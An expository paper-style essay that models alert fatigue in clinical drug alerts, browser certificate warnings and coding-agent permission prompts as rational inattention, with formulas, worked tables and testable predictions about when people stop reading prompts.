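# Alert fatigue and permission-prompt habituation as rational inattention

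## Ignored alerts and prompts: the facts to be explained

Many computer systems interrupt people to warn of a possible danger or to ask permission to continue. Hospital software, web browsers and AI programming tools all do this, and in each setting people click past most of the messages. Researchers disagree about whether the users are at fault.

### Three interruptions

*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the alerts doctors saw when prescribing drugs in 2013 at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. When a doctor tried to sign a batch of orders in the electronic record system, the software checked for possible interactions between a new drug and one the patient already took. If it found one, a window blocked all further work until the doctor responded. The window gave only the categories of the two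 drugs, so the doctor had to press "Details" to learn which drugs they were and how bad the interaction might be. "Override" closed the window and let the order through, and "Erase Order" cancelled it. Warnings about allergies and duplicate orders appeared in the same window, in the same font and colour, and the duplicate warning appeared even for drugs that doctors routinely reorder several times a day.

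The patient suffers the injury if the doctor wrongly overrides an alert, and goes without a useful drug if the doctor needlessly cancels the prescription. The doctor spends time on every alert, whether or not it contains anything worth knowing.

A browser's certificate warning interrupts someone who wanted to read mail or pay a bill. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the website sends a certificate, a digital document that ties the site's name to its encryption key. If the certificate has expired, names a different site or comes from an issuer the browser does not recognise, the browser shows a warning instead of the page. The cause may be an attacker intercepting the connection or an administrator who forgot to renew the certificate, and an ordinary user sees little on the screen that would help tell which. A user who turns back has to abandon the task, but one who wrongly continues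 can lose a password or some money and, on an office computer, can expose the employer as well.

The newest case is the coding agent, a program in which a language model writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's documentation for its agent, Claude Code, shows a typical permission request in Manual mode. The developer sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the shell command (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The possible answers include yes, no, and yes without being asked again about commands of the same form. Commands that only read files, such as `ls` or `grep`, ordinarily run without a request.

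This developer sees more than the Bayview doctor did, since the exact command is on the screen. But `npm test` runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and the request does not display the script. A mistaken approval can hurt the developer, colleagues or customers. On the ten-point scale of harm in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database (one that a live service depends on) scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Anthropic announced in the same piece that, from 14 August 2026, a classifier (a separate automated check) would review the agent's actions in new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans unless the user had set another default. Manual mode remains available.

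### Terms

An *alert* is a message from a system to tell a person that something may be wrong and that they should look or act. The doctor's window and the certificate warning are alerts. A *permission prompt* is a request that a person approve or refuse one action before a program or AI agent carries it out. Alerts normally appear because a rule has detected something at least slightly suspicious. A permission prompt may appear only because the action, such as running `npm test`, belongs to a class that needs approval, even if nothing about it is suspicious. Real dangers are therefore likely to be rare among prompts, though how rare depends on the agent and the work.

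To *override* an alert is to proceed despite it. The word carries no verdict on whether proceeding was right.

*Alert fatigue* here means a falling response to alerts as their number or uselessness grows, whatever the cause. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, call the concept "poorly defined", and published definitions do differ. One, which *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* takes from the Dutch researcher Heleen van der Sijs, describes a mental state in which alerts take up too much time and mental energy, so the clinician overrides relevant alerts along with irrelevant ones. Another, which *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes, describes a physician's declining response to a particular type of alert as it is repeated. The first definition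 includes overload as the cause, and the second includes repetition. Because the cause is in dispute, it is better to define alert fatigue by the falling response alone.

*Habituation* is a narrower term, meaning that a response to a stimulus weakens automatically because the stimulus is repeated. Biologists do not count a response that weakens because the senses or muscles are tired. Habituation is one possible cause of alert fatigue. A person who has habituated to a warning responds to it less without having decided to, just as someone who lives by a railway stops noticing the trains.

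### Justified overrides and missed dangers

Suppose a doctor knows that two drugs interact, wants the patient to have both, and has already ordered blood tests to watch for trouble. If an alert about the interaction appears and the doctor overrides it, the override is not a mistake. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the literature on how physicians respond to such alerts. They concluded that overriding may often be justified and that harm following an override is not always preventable. They also called for distinguishing appropriate alerts from useful ones. The alert in the example is pharmacologically correct but not useful, because the doctor already knows about the interaction.

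PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, states that most alerts from drug-ordering systems are clinically inconsequential, so in most cases clinicians should ignore them. The problem, according to the primer, is that clinicians then ignore the critical alerts too.

A missed danger is an override or approval that lets through a harm the person could have stopped by paying attention. For drug alerts, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* links every inappropriate override to a potential adverse drug event, a possible injury from medication. The software records the same click whether the override was appropriate or inappropriate, and whether the doctor read the alert and judged it harmless or read nothing and happened to be right. Acceptances can be just as hard to interpret.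 At Bayview, the researchers could not determine whether a doctor who erased an order later entered it again.

### Ten thousand prompts

An example shows why the usual measures of good performance don't work here. *Prevalence* is the share of alerts or prompts that concern a real danger. A *false alarm* is an alert or prompt that does not. The *detection rate* is the share of truly dangerous items that the person stops. In an invented stream of 10,000 permission prompts, 10 are dangerous, so the prevalence is 0.1% and the other 9,990 prompts are false alarms. The careful reader in the table catches 8 of the 10 dangers, a detection rate of 80%, and mistakenly refuses 100 safe actions.

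| How the person answers | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions refused | Correct answers | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 | 9,990 (99.9%) | 0% |
| Reads each prompt with care | 8 of 10 | 100 | 9,898 (99.0%) | 80% |
| Refuses everything | 10 of 10 | 9,990 | 10 (0.1%) | 100% |

A person who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time but catches nothing. A careful reader does useful work but gets more answers wrong, and so scores lower when the two are judged by their share of correct answers.

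The approval rate is no better as a measure. A flawless reader of this stream would approve 99.9% of the prompts, and someone who never reads them would approve 100%. A high rate, such as the 97% that Anthropic reports for Claude Code, is therefore not enough to judge how carefully people read. That also requires knowing how common dangerous prompts are, and preferably which ones were dangerous.

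Attention also takes time. At ten seconds a prompt, the careful reader spends nearly 28 hours on the whole stream, or about three and a half hours for each danger stopped, not counting the delay from 100 needless refusals. Those hours are wasted if the typical danger is an overwritten scratch file, but probably worthwhile if it is the loss of a production database. The table can't be used to decide whether careful reading is worthwhile, because it counts errors without measuring the harm they cause.

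### Two readings of the same behaviour

On one reading, people who click through alerts and prompts are failing at a task they ought to perform because they have become careless, numb, or lazy. The field's language tends to reflect this view. PSNet writes of busy workers who become desensitized, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The dangers are real and the warning was on the screen, so if a patient is harmed, it is natural to blame whoever dismissed it.

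The other reading is that people are using their limited attention where it does some good. Cormac Herley, then at Microsoft, argued this for computer security in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He argues that users' rejection of security advice is entirely rational in economic terms, contrary to the common complaint that they are "hopelessly lazy and unmotivated on security questions." The advice offers protection from the direct losses attacks cause, but he considers the effort of following it a far greater burden. For example, he claims that 100% of certificate warnings appear to be false positives, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (2009).

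If that were exactly true, nobody would have a reason to read a warning. But the claim is sweeping and concerns the warnings of 2009. Past false alarms also don't guarantee that the next warning is false, and attackers may find interception more attractive once everybody ignores the warnings against it.

This second reading rests on an idea from Herbert Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits use up lettuce. "A wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", so somebody has to decide where the attention goes.

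Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints extracts in which Simon also argues that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He invites his friends to work out what their newspaper costs them, including the time they spend reading it. He argues that an information system lightens an organisation's load only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. An alert system can easily fail that test, and its developers may have little reason to mind, because clinicians are the ones who spend time on superfluous alerts. PSNet cites a 2016 commentary that says developers of clinical software have hesitated to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient comes to harm where no warning appeared.

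Economists have since built a formal theory on this idea. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) surveys the theory, in which people cannot process all the information available to them, so they choose what to attend to by weighing the benefit of better decisions against the effort of making them.

"Sensible" in this reading means sensible given what the person stands to gain or lose and how common the person believes danger to be. A doctor who skims alerts to get through a full clinic may be making a reasonable choice about the doctor's own time and still a poor one for the patient. The belief can also be wrong, as when someone who has met a thousand false alarms puts the danger at zero when it is one in five hundred. Calling the behaviour sensible therefore does not excuse it or make the outcome safe. The two readings do, however, call for different remedies. If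 people miss warnings because they have grown numb to them, changing how the warnings look might regain their attention. If they skip alerts because reading them isn't worth the effort, the effect of a new look should wear off quickly, and it is better to send fewer and more informative alerts. Ancker and colleagues similarly distinguish two mechanisms in clinics. Cutting uninformative alerts should help clinicians who are overloaded, while retiring old alerts or changing how they look should help those desensitized by repetition.

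### What different kinds of evidence can show

A high override rate fits both readings, so we need other evidence to tell them apart. We can use theory to predict how someone for whom attention takes effort would respond to changes in prevalence or stakes, but this does not establish that real people behave that way.

Laboratory experimenters set the prevalence and payoffs and know which items are dangerous, so they can measure the detection rate directly. But the setting is artificial, because participants know they are being studied, their own patients or files are rarely at risk, and an afternoon of prompts is a poor substitute for years of them. Also, at the prevalence in the table, a participant who answers 500 prompts will more likely than not see no dangerous ones. Experimenters therefore tend to add dangerous prompts, but the higher prevalence may make ignoring prompts less sensible.

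Records from hospitals and software companies cover a vast amount of real work with real consequences. They show what people clicked, but often not whether they read the alert. Judging whether an override was justified usually requires an expert to review the case separately. Comparisons between people can also mislead, because a doctor who receives many alerts probably also has sicker patients, and either fact could explain a low acceptance rate.

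Field trials change the alerts in a working clinic or company and compare what happens with and without the change. If the new version is assigned at random, a difference in response can be attributed to the change. However, trials usually measure how often people accept an alert, and a trial needs a great many patients to detect a difference in serious harm. A trial that removes some alerts and redesigns the rest at the same time also cannot show which change caused any effect.

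## How a person with costly attention answers one prompt

If people skip prompts because reading them isn't worthwhile, we should be able to work out when it is. That depends on how likely danger is, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and how much effort it takes to check. Effort is the hardest of these to measure. The economist Christopher Sims proposed a measure in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003). He assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, as a telegraph wire carries only so many symbols a minute. He took the measure of capacity from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, so economists call a cost of attention in these units a Shannon cost.

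### Paying for information before acting

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applies this idea to a choice among a few options, such as the buttons on a prompt. The person starts with a prior, which here is their belief, before reading anything, about how likely the action is to be dangerous. They decide what to find out, spend effort finding it out, and then pick the option that looks best given what they learned. Sims gave his decision-maker a fixed capacity for information, whereas Matějka and McKay let theirs gather as much as they like, with each unit taking the same effort.

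What the person pays for is a reduction in uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. Someone who thinks an action equally likely to be safe or dangerous has the highest entropy possible with two outcomes, and someone who is 99.9% sure it is safe has very little. If q is the believed probability of danger, then

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

*Mutual information* is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the person's beliefs after looking. If looking leaves every belief where it was, the mutual information is zero and the person pays nothing. Matějka and McKay justify the measure by imagining someone who learns by asking yes-or-no questions at so much per question. If the person chooses the questions well, the expected number of questions is proportional to the mutual information. The person then chooses what to learn, and how to act on it, so as to maximise

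expected payoff − λ × mutual information.

Here λ is the *price of attention*, the cost to the person of one more unit of information, measured in the same units as the payoffs. It covers more than how hard the prompt is to read. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017), which applies the theory to a manager's decisions, interprets the cost per unit of information as the value of the manager's attention in other tasks. A developer with a deadline in an hour therefore has a higher λ than one who is waiting for a program to compile, even if they see the same prompt. When many prompts draw on the same limited attention, λ will depend on how many there are, but for a single prompt we can take it as given.

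The theory assumes that a person with limited attention solves this problem correctly, which may seem odd. Maćkowiak and colleagues respond that it is an "as-if" model, best suited to decisions that people make repeatedly. A manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day has learned which lines to look at and doesn't work it out again for each applicant. By the same reasoning, the theory should fit a developer's thousandth permission prompt better than the first, and fit badly when the developer sees something new.

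### The choice rule

Consider one prompt with two buttons, approve and stop. Approving a safe action costs nothing, and neither does stopping a dangerous one. Approving a dangerous action costs the person L, and stopping a safe one costs c, for example the time needed to notice the mistake and run the command again. The prior probability of danger is μ. Let p be the share of all such prompts that the person stops. Matějka and McKay's general result then becomes

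P(stop, if dangerous) = p / (p + (1 − p) e^(−L/λ))

P(stop, if safe) = p e^(−c/λ) / (p e^(−c/λ) + 1 − p).

Economists call this a logit rule, in which the better option is more likely but not certain. If p were one half, only the payoffs and λ would matter. Otherwise, the person is biased toward the more common answer and acts as though it had an extra payoff.

For example, suppose c = 1, L = 50 and λ = 10, all in minutes of the person's own time, and one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. The best strategy (worked out below) is then to stop 0.37% of prompts, which makes the bonus for approving about 56 minutes. This is slightly more than the 50 minutes at stake when the action is dangerous, so the person approves most of the dangerous actions.

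The person chooses this bias toward clicking "yes" along with the rest of their strategy, and it changes when the prior or the payoffs change, though an observer would probably call it a habit. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, the bias shrinks to about 22 minutes and the person stops nearly all the dangerous ones.

The person in this model also learns only enough to pick a button. Matějka and McKay prove that under an optimal strategy each action corresponds to a single belief, because attention spent on a distinction that doesn't alter the choice is wasted. Someone who has decided to approve doesn't go on to check whether the command is very safe or only fairly safe.

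### When the best choice is not to read

The choice rule doesn't determine p. It holds even for someone who approves everything, whether or not that is sensible. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, supplied the missing condition, a test for whether an option should ever be chosen. Engh (2026) has since derived both the rule and the test another way, and extended them beyond a finite list of options.

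To apply the test, suppose the person approves everything. Stopping would be better by L if the action is dangerous and worse by c if it is safe. Divide each of these advantages by λ, take the exponential, and average using the prior. If the average is no more than 1, the person should never stop anything:

μ e^(L/λ) + (1 − μ) e^(−c/λ) ≤ 1.

Solving for μ gives the lower threshold:

μ_low = (1 − e^(−c/λ)) / (e^(L/λ) − e^(−c/λ)).

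The same test applied to someone who stops everything gives the upper one:

μ_high = (e^(c/λ) − 1) / (e^(c/λ) − e^(−L/λ)).

At or below μ_low, the person approves without reading. At or above μ_high, danger is so likely that the person stops the action without reading. These two ranges make up the *no-attention region*, where the best choice is to answer without reading. Maćkowiak and colleagues find the same pattern in a hiring example. If an employer's first impression of an applicant's group is favourable or unfavourable enough, the employer accepts or rejects the applicant without looking further.

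The exponentials appear because reading lets the person be selective. Someone who can't read the prompts should compare plain averages and approve whenever μ is below c/(L + c), which is about 2% with the numbers above. Someone who can read them may be able to stop only the few bad ones, so a rare but large loss has more weight in the decision, and μ_low is well below 2%. As λ rises, the two thresholds approach 2% from either side, until reading isn't worthwhile at any prior. As λ falls towards zero, they move apart to 0 and 100%, and the person reads everything.

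Between the thresholds the person does read, and two more formulas complete the solution. The person ends up with one of two beliefs: danger has probability μ_low if they approve and μ_high if they stop. These beliefs must average out to the prior, so

P(stop) = (μ − μ_low) / (μ_high − μ_low).

A share μ_high of the stopped prompts are dangerous, which gives the detection rate:

detection rate = μ_high × P(stop) / μ.

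### The example in numbers

With c = 1, L = 50 and λ = 10, μ_low is about 0.065% and μ_high is about 9.6%. The table applies the formulas to streams of 10,000 prompts. The person treats each prompt as a separate problem and knows the prevalence in every row. The last column converts the cost of attention into seconds.

| Prevalence | Detection rate | Dangers missed | Safe actions stopped | Attention per prompt |
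|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0% | 5.0 of 5 | 0 | 0 s |
| 0.1% | 36% | 6.4 of 10 | 34 | 0.8 s |
| 0.2% | 68% | 6.4 of 20 | 129 | 2.8 s |
| 1% | 94% | 5.8 of 100 | 889 | 12 s |
| 5% | 99% | 3.1 of 500 | 4,693 | 19 s |
| 10% | 100% | 0 of 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 s |

The detection rate falls from 94% to 36% and then to zero because the prevalence changes between rows, while the person remains equally able and conscientious. At 1% prevalence, the person also stops about nine safe actions for every dangerous one. This is reasonable because a needless refusal wastes one minute, while a missed danger loses 50.

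By these figures, the careful reader in the earlier example loses more time than someone who approves everything unread. Reading 10,000 prompts at ten seconds each takes 1,667 minutes. The needless refusals add 100 minutes and the two missed dangers add another 100, for a total of 1,867. Approving everything unread loses only 500 minutes, from ten dangers at 50 minutes each. Reading this carefully would be worthwhile only if each missed danger meant a loss of more than about 220 minutes.

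The figures for a prevalence of 0.1% need some caution because, by the person's own accounting, the best strategy saves only about 8 minutes over all 10,000 prompts compared with approving everything unread. A real person could easily overlook a gain that small or lose it through a moment's boredom, so finding that people detect nothing at this prevalence would hardly count against the theory. At 1%, the saving is about 30 hours, so reading nothing would be a serious mistake.

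All of this depends on the person's prior, which may be wrong. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that the theory works just as well with a mistaken prior, but that the mistake then does more harm because it distorts what people attend to as well as how they interpret it. Suppose one prompt in five hundred is dangerous, but the person thinks it is one in two thousand. With the right belief they would catch 68% of the dangers, but with the wrong one they read nothing and catch none. Because they read nothing, they also never see the evidence that would correct the belief, and they find out only when something goes wrong or somebody tells them.

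### Why approved prompts stay equally dangerous

The column of missed dangers shows that slightly fewer dangerous prompts get past the person when the prevalence rises from 0.1% to 1%, even though there are ten times as many of them. The share of approved prompts that are dangerous is 0.065% in both cases, and it stays at μ_low throughout the range in which the person reads.

Caplin and colleagues' conditions for an optimal strategy show why. The probability the person assigns to danger when they stop an action must be e^(L/λ) times the probability they assign to it when they approve, or about 148 times if L/λ = 5. The probability they assign to safety when they stop must likewise be e^(−c/λ) times the probability when they approve. These two equations have two unknowns, and their solutions are μ_high and μ_low. The prior appears in neither equation, so the two beliefs depend only on the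 payoffs and λ. The prior determines how often the person reaches each belief.

The person's belief starts at the prior and moves up or down between 0 and 100% as they read. When it falls to μ_low, the remaining doubt is too small to be worth any more attention, so the person approves. When it rises to μ_high, they stop the action. A belief that starts higher reaches μ_high more often and usually has further to fall to μ_low, but the two thresholds stay the same. Caplin and colleagues note a link between results of this kind and the drift-diffusion model in psychology, in which people gather evidence until it reaches a boundary and then act.

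Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, call the property "locally invariant posteriors". A posterior is the belief someone holds after looking. The property is local because it holds only while the prior stays between the two end points. Outside them, the person should learn nothing, and the share of approved prompts that are dangerous is then the prevalence of danger among all prompts.

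Making a system safer before its prompts reach a person may therefore not reduce the number of dangers that get through. Suppose an improvement to a coding agent prevents nine in ten of the dangerous actions it would have proposed, so their prevalence drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the developer comes to know this. The number of dangers that get through rises from 5.8 to 6.4 in 10,000 prompts, because the developer now reads less. The developer is better off, since needless refusals fall from 889 to 34 and attention per prompt falls from twelve seconds to under one. But a customer whose data the agent might delete is no safer. The customer would gain only if the prevalence fell well below μ_low, the level at which the developer stops reading altogether.

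### If every reading takes half a minute

The example has so far used the Shannon cost of attention. Alternatively, reading a prompt could take a fixed amount of effort k, after which the person knows for certain whether the action is dangerous. Dean and Neligh's general version of rational inattention includes such all-or-nothing models, so someone who behaves this way is still rationally inattentive.

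Approving a prompt unread loses μL on average, so a person who would otherwise approve should read only if μL exceeds k. With L = 50 and k = 0.5, or thirty seconds, the threshold is a prevalence of 1%, about 15 times the 0.065% threshold under the Shannon cost. The detection rate jumps from zero to 100% at this threshold, whereas it rises gradually under the Shannon cost. The share of approved prompts that are dangerous, which is constant under the Shannon cost, now rises with the prevalence up to 1% and then drops to zero.

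Reading also stops being worthwhile when danger is likely enough, because the person can refuse the action unread, with an expected loss of (1 − μ)c. With k = 0.5, they do so once danger is more likely than not. If reading takes longer than about 59 seconds, they never read, whatever the prevalence, because they always expect to lose less by either approving unread or refusing and accepting the lost minute.

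The two thresholds differ because, under the Shannon cost, rarer dangers take less effort to check for. With λ = 10, becoming certain about a prompt takes effort equal to λ times the entropy of the prior. That is 34 seconds at a prevalence of 1%, close to the half-minute in the fixed-cost example, but under 5 seconds at 0.1% and nearly 7 minutes at 50%. Checking a command therefore takes almost 90 times less effort when 0.1% of commands are dangerous than when half are. This is unrealistic, since people don't read a shell script 90 times faster when most scripts are harmless.

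At a prevalence of 0.1%, the entropy is equivalent to about one yes-or-no question for every 88 prompts. A person could get near that rate only if one question covered a whole batch of prompts ("Is anything in here dangerous?") and someone could answer it without checking each prompt. Maćkowiak and colleagues make the same point about an experiment in which people judge whether a screen shows more red balls or more blue ones. Entropy would be a good measure of the effort if people could ask somebody who already knew the answer, but not if they have to count the balls. They also mention Sims's example of a prospector who wants to know whether there is oil underground. The only way to find out is to drill a test well, which costs the same whatever the prospector expected.

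A raw shell command is closer to the test well. It shows what the computer will execute, and the developer has to work out whether the result would be harmful. For `npm test`, that means opening the script behind it, which takes the same effort however common malicious scripts are.

The Shannon cost also does not depend on how alike two commands look. The command `rm -r ./build` deletes a folder inside the current project, while `rm -r /build`, which differs by a single dot, deletes one at the top level of the disk. Under the Shannon cost, telling them apart is no harder than telling either of them from a command that prints the date. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) summarises the criticism that similar outcomes ought to be harder to distinguish, and that a measure without that property can predict the wrong behaviour. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive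 Behavior*, describe the Shannon model as an ideal case in which only information relevant to the payoffs affects what people do. A real prompt comes nearer to this ideal if it states the relevant fact plainly, for instance "This will delete 4,000 rows from the live customer database".

Some of what follows from the Shannon cost also holds without it. The published version of the same paper, *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (2022), identifies two properties that together single out the Shannon cost: beliefs after looking don't change with small changes in the prior, and only payoffs matter. Some cost functions keep the first property and drop the second. Under those, some dangers can be harder to recognise than others, but the danger among approved prompts still stays constant while people read. Breaking that result would take something like a fixed reading cost. In the laboratory, Dean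 and Neligh (2023) found that people adjust their attention to incentives, though not in the way a Shannon cost implies.

How strongly people respond to their own stakes also differs between the two costs. L is the loss to the person who answers the prompt, which may be much smaller than the total harm, as when a doctor's mistaken override injures a patient. The next table keeps the total harm at 50 minutes and varies the share that counts for the person deciding.

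| Loss that counts for the person | Reading starts at (Shannon cost, λ = 10) | Reading starts at (fixed cost, k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (all of it) | 0.065% | 1% |
| 25 (half) | 0.84% | 2% |
| 10 (a fifth) | 5.2% | 5% |

Halving the person's stake doubles the threshold under the fixed cost and raises it thirteenfold under the Shannon cost. The two thresholds nearly coincide when a fifth of the harm is at stake, so the fifteenfold gap depends on these particular numbers. Under either cost, a person who counts only a fifth of the harm reads nothing at a prevalence of 1%, whereas someone who counted all of it would catch 94% of the dangers under the Shannon cost. Matějka and McKay show that multiplying all the payoffs by some number has the same effect on behaviour as dividing λ by it. So it can be impossible to tell from someone's answers alone whether they find prompts hard to read or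 just have little to lose.

An extra button can make behavior under the two attention costs differ even more. Matějka and McKay prove that adding an option can make an existing option more popular, because it can give people a new reason to pay attention. Claude Code's button for approving without being asked again is such an option. Suppose this standing approval saves half a minute later if the command is safe and loses 100 minutes if it is dangerous. If 0.05% of commands are dangerous, a person with only the original two buttons approves everything unread. With the third button and a Shannon cost, the person never approves just once. They grant standing approval to nearly every command, but first read enough to stop about 99% of the dangerous ones. If reading instead takes a fixed half-minute, they grant standing approval without reading, and the extra button makes things worse.

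### Predictions

The following predictions can be tested against people's behavior. Some hold under any reasonable cost function for attention, while others depend on which cost function is correct.

1. When people believe that danger has become rarer, they detect a smaller share of the dangers that remain, even if the prompts and the payoffs are unchanged. The decline is gradual under a Shannon cost and abrupt under a fixed reading cost. Repetition has no effect of its own. If the person's belief and the price of attention stay the same, the thousandth prompt gets as much attention as the first.

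2. As long as people are reading, a change in prevalence that they know about leaves the share of dangers among approved prompts where it was. This holds for the Shannon cost and its close relatives. Under a fixed cost with perfect detection, that share rises with prevalence until people start to read, and then falls to zero.

3. People read more when they themselves have more to lose from a missed danger. Greater harm to somebody else changes nothing unless the person cares about it or has to answer for it. A higher cost of refusing safe actions makes people approve more readily.

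4. Prompts that make danger quicker to recognise raise the detection rate and lower the prevalence at which people begin to read. A new colour or layout that leaves the reading just as hard, and isn't itself a sign of danger, has no lasting effect. If all prompts were perfectly legible, people should behave more as the Shannon cost implies, and if they were raw commands, more as a fixed cost does.

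5. In the lower part of the no-attention region, people approve dangerous and safe prompts at the same rate and spend almost no time on either. A modest improvement in legibility, stakes or prevalence makes no difference there unless it carries the person across the threshold. An improvement that has no effect in one setting may therefore work well in another where danger is only a little more common.

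6. People in that region are slow to notice when danger becomes more common, because they don't read the prompts that would show it. Their attention returns after they suffer a loss or hear of one, or when a trustworthy source tells them the true prevalence.

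## How a stream of prompts shares one attention budget

The calculations for a single prompt took λ, the value of a unit of attention, as given. But when a developer faces 200 prompts in a day, each minute spent on one leaves less time for the others. The *attention budget* is the total attention a person has for a stream of alerts or prompts in a given period. If it runs out before the person has read every prompt, λ depends on what else is waiting to be read.

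Economists would call λ a shadow price here, meaning the loss the person could avoid by using one more unit of attention in the best way available. Someone with a fixed capacity, as in Sims's version of the theory, behaves like someone who pays a price per unit that is just high enough to make them use exactly that capacity.

### Twenty minutes for 200 prompts

Suppose each of the 200 prompts takes 30 seconds to read and the developer can spare 20 minutes. The developer can then read 40 prompts, or 20% of them. If all the prompts look alike until someone reads them, any 40 the developer picks will contain, on average, 20% of the dangers. Even a conscientious developer will therefore detect at most 20% of the dangers on average, and fewer if they misjudge some of the prompts they read.

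Now suppose the system ranks the prompts by risk, shows only the 40 riskiest and approves the rest automatically. If those 40 contain 80% of the dangers, a developer can catch up to 80% in the same 20 minutes, and the other 20% get through unseen. A developer who recognises four in five of the dangers they read about would catch 64%, compared with 16% without the ranking. The gain comes entirely from the quality of the ranking, since 40 prompts chosen at random would again contain only 20% of the dangers.

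People can usually do some of this ranking themselves, because they can tell something about a prompt at a glance. Say the 200 prompts fall into three groups that the developer recognises instantly, and missing a danger loses the developer 100 minutes.

| Group | Prompts | Chance of danger | Loss avoided per minute of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 30 | 4% | 8 minutes |
| Medium risk | 70 | 1% | 2 minutes |
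| Low risk | 100 | 0.1% | 12 seconds |

The developer should read all 30 high-risk prompts, which takes 15 minutes, and spend the last five minutes on ten of the medium-risk ones. On average, this covers 1.3 of the 2 dangers in the stream, or 65%. The last minute of reading avoids two minutes of loss, so another use of that minute would have to save more than two minutes to be better. The low-risk prompts wouldn't be worth reading even if the developer had the whole day free.

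If the volume doubles and the mix stays the same, the developer gets 60 high-risk prompts and has time to read only 40. The detection rate falls to 40%, and the value of an extra minute of reading rises from two minutes to eight. The developer now approves every medium-risk prompt unread, although those prompts are as dangerous as before. This fits the definition of alert fatigue, but neither repetition nor carelessness contributed to it.

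The right order for reading prompts depends on the loss avoided per minute of reading, not on the chance of danger alone. If a medium-risk prompt took five seconds to read, reading it would avoid 12 minutes of loss per minute spent, so it should come before the high-risk ones.

A Shannon cost makes the decline more gradual. In the earlier example with a prevalence of 1%, a person with λ = 10 caught 94% of the dangers in 10,000 prompts and missed about 6. If 20,000 prompts arrive and the person can take in no more information in total, λ has to rise to about 17. The detection rate drops to about 73%, and the person misses about 55 dangers, nine times as many as before. The share of dangers among approved prompts also rises, from 0.065% to about 0.31%. The prediction that this share stays constant when prevalence changes holds only if λ also stays constant, so an experiment testing it has to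 hold the number of prompts fixed.

### Senders who don't pay for attention

When someone adds an alert to a full stream, it takes attention away from the other alerts. The sender gains if somebody reads the new alert but loses nothing if somebody misses an old one. Economists call harm that falls on people outside the decision a negative externality. Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, argue that every false alarm or unnecessary interaction in computer security imposes such harm on everyone else who could have used that "chunk of attention", and that security software overuses attention as a result.

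Suppose one tool sends the 200 look-alike prompts, which contain two dangers. A developer who can read 40 of them catches 0.4 dangers on average. Then the maker of another tool adds 200 prompts that look the same but contain only 0.2 dangers on average. The developer can now read only a tenth of all prompts, and catches an average of 0.02 dangers from the new tool, up from none, and 0.2 from the old one, down from 0.4. The new tool's maker gains slightly, but the total caught falls by almost half, from 0.4 to 0.22. A maker who mainly fears liability, as developers of clinical software reportedly do, benefits from adding prompts even if nobody reads them.

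The damage would be much smaller if the developer could tell the two tools apart at a glance and ignore the new one. Doctors at Bayview had little chance to do this because the hospital's different kinds of warning looked alike. Senders whose alerts are being ignored also have a reason to make them look more urgent, and once every sender has done so, the alerts look alike again. Banks that report too many harmless transactions as suspicious create the same difficulty for the officials who read the reports.

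Böhme and Grossklags outline a lump-of-attention model. If attention is a fixed lump, every second spent on a useless alert is lost to other alerts. In practice, people can stretch their attention budget somewhat. A doctor may stay late to finish the alerts, so that an extra one takes time from the doctor's evening instead of from other alerts. In both cases, the sender loses none of its own time. Giving each sender a quota of interruptions could help, but somebody would need authority over all the senders. Somebody at a hospital has that authority over its record system, but nobody has it over the twenty companies whose programs a person installs on a home computer.

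### Herley's sums

Herley says security advice has the same problem. He compares the people who write it to villagers who overgraze a common pasture, because each new rule may do some good but together the rules demand more effort than any user can give. The "externalities" in his title are the indirect losses from online crime, above all the time users spend protecting themselves, rather than this overuse of their effort.

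By his test, advice is worth following only if it takes less effort than its benefit, which is the reduction in a user's chance of becoming a victim multiplied by the harm a victim suffers. For example, if an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, the average user loses six minutes a year. Advice that takes more than about one second a day then takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

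Herley applies the test to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into typing their passwords. He uses an estimate that 0.37% of users fall victim each year. If each victim loses ten hours, the average loss across all users is 2.2 minutes a year. Inspecting web addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long.

The conclusion would hold even if these figures were far off. Even a five-second check once a week takes over four minutes a year. Spending a minute a day would be worthwhile only if the average victim lost more than 1,600 hours. Home users rarely lose anything like that, partly because, as Herley points out, American banks generally refunded stolen money. But a company might lose far more if one employee's stolen password let an attacker into its network. His argument is therefore much stronger for home users than for employees.

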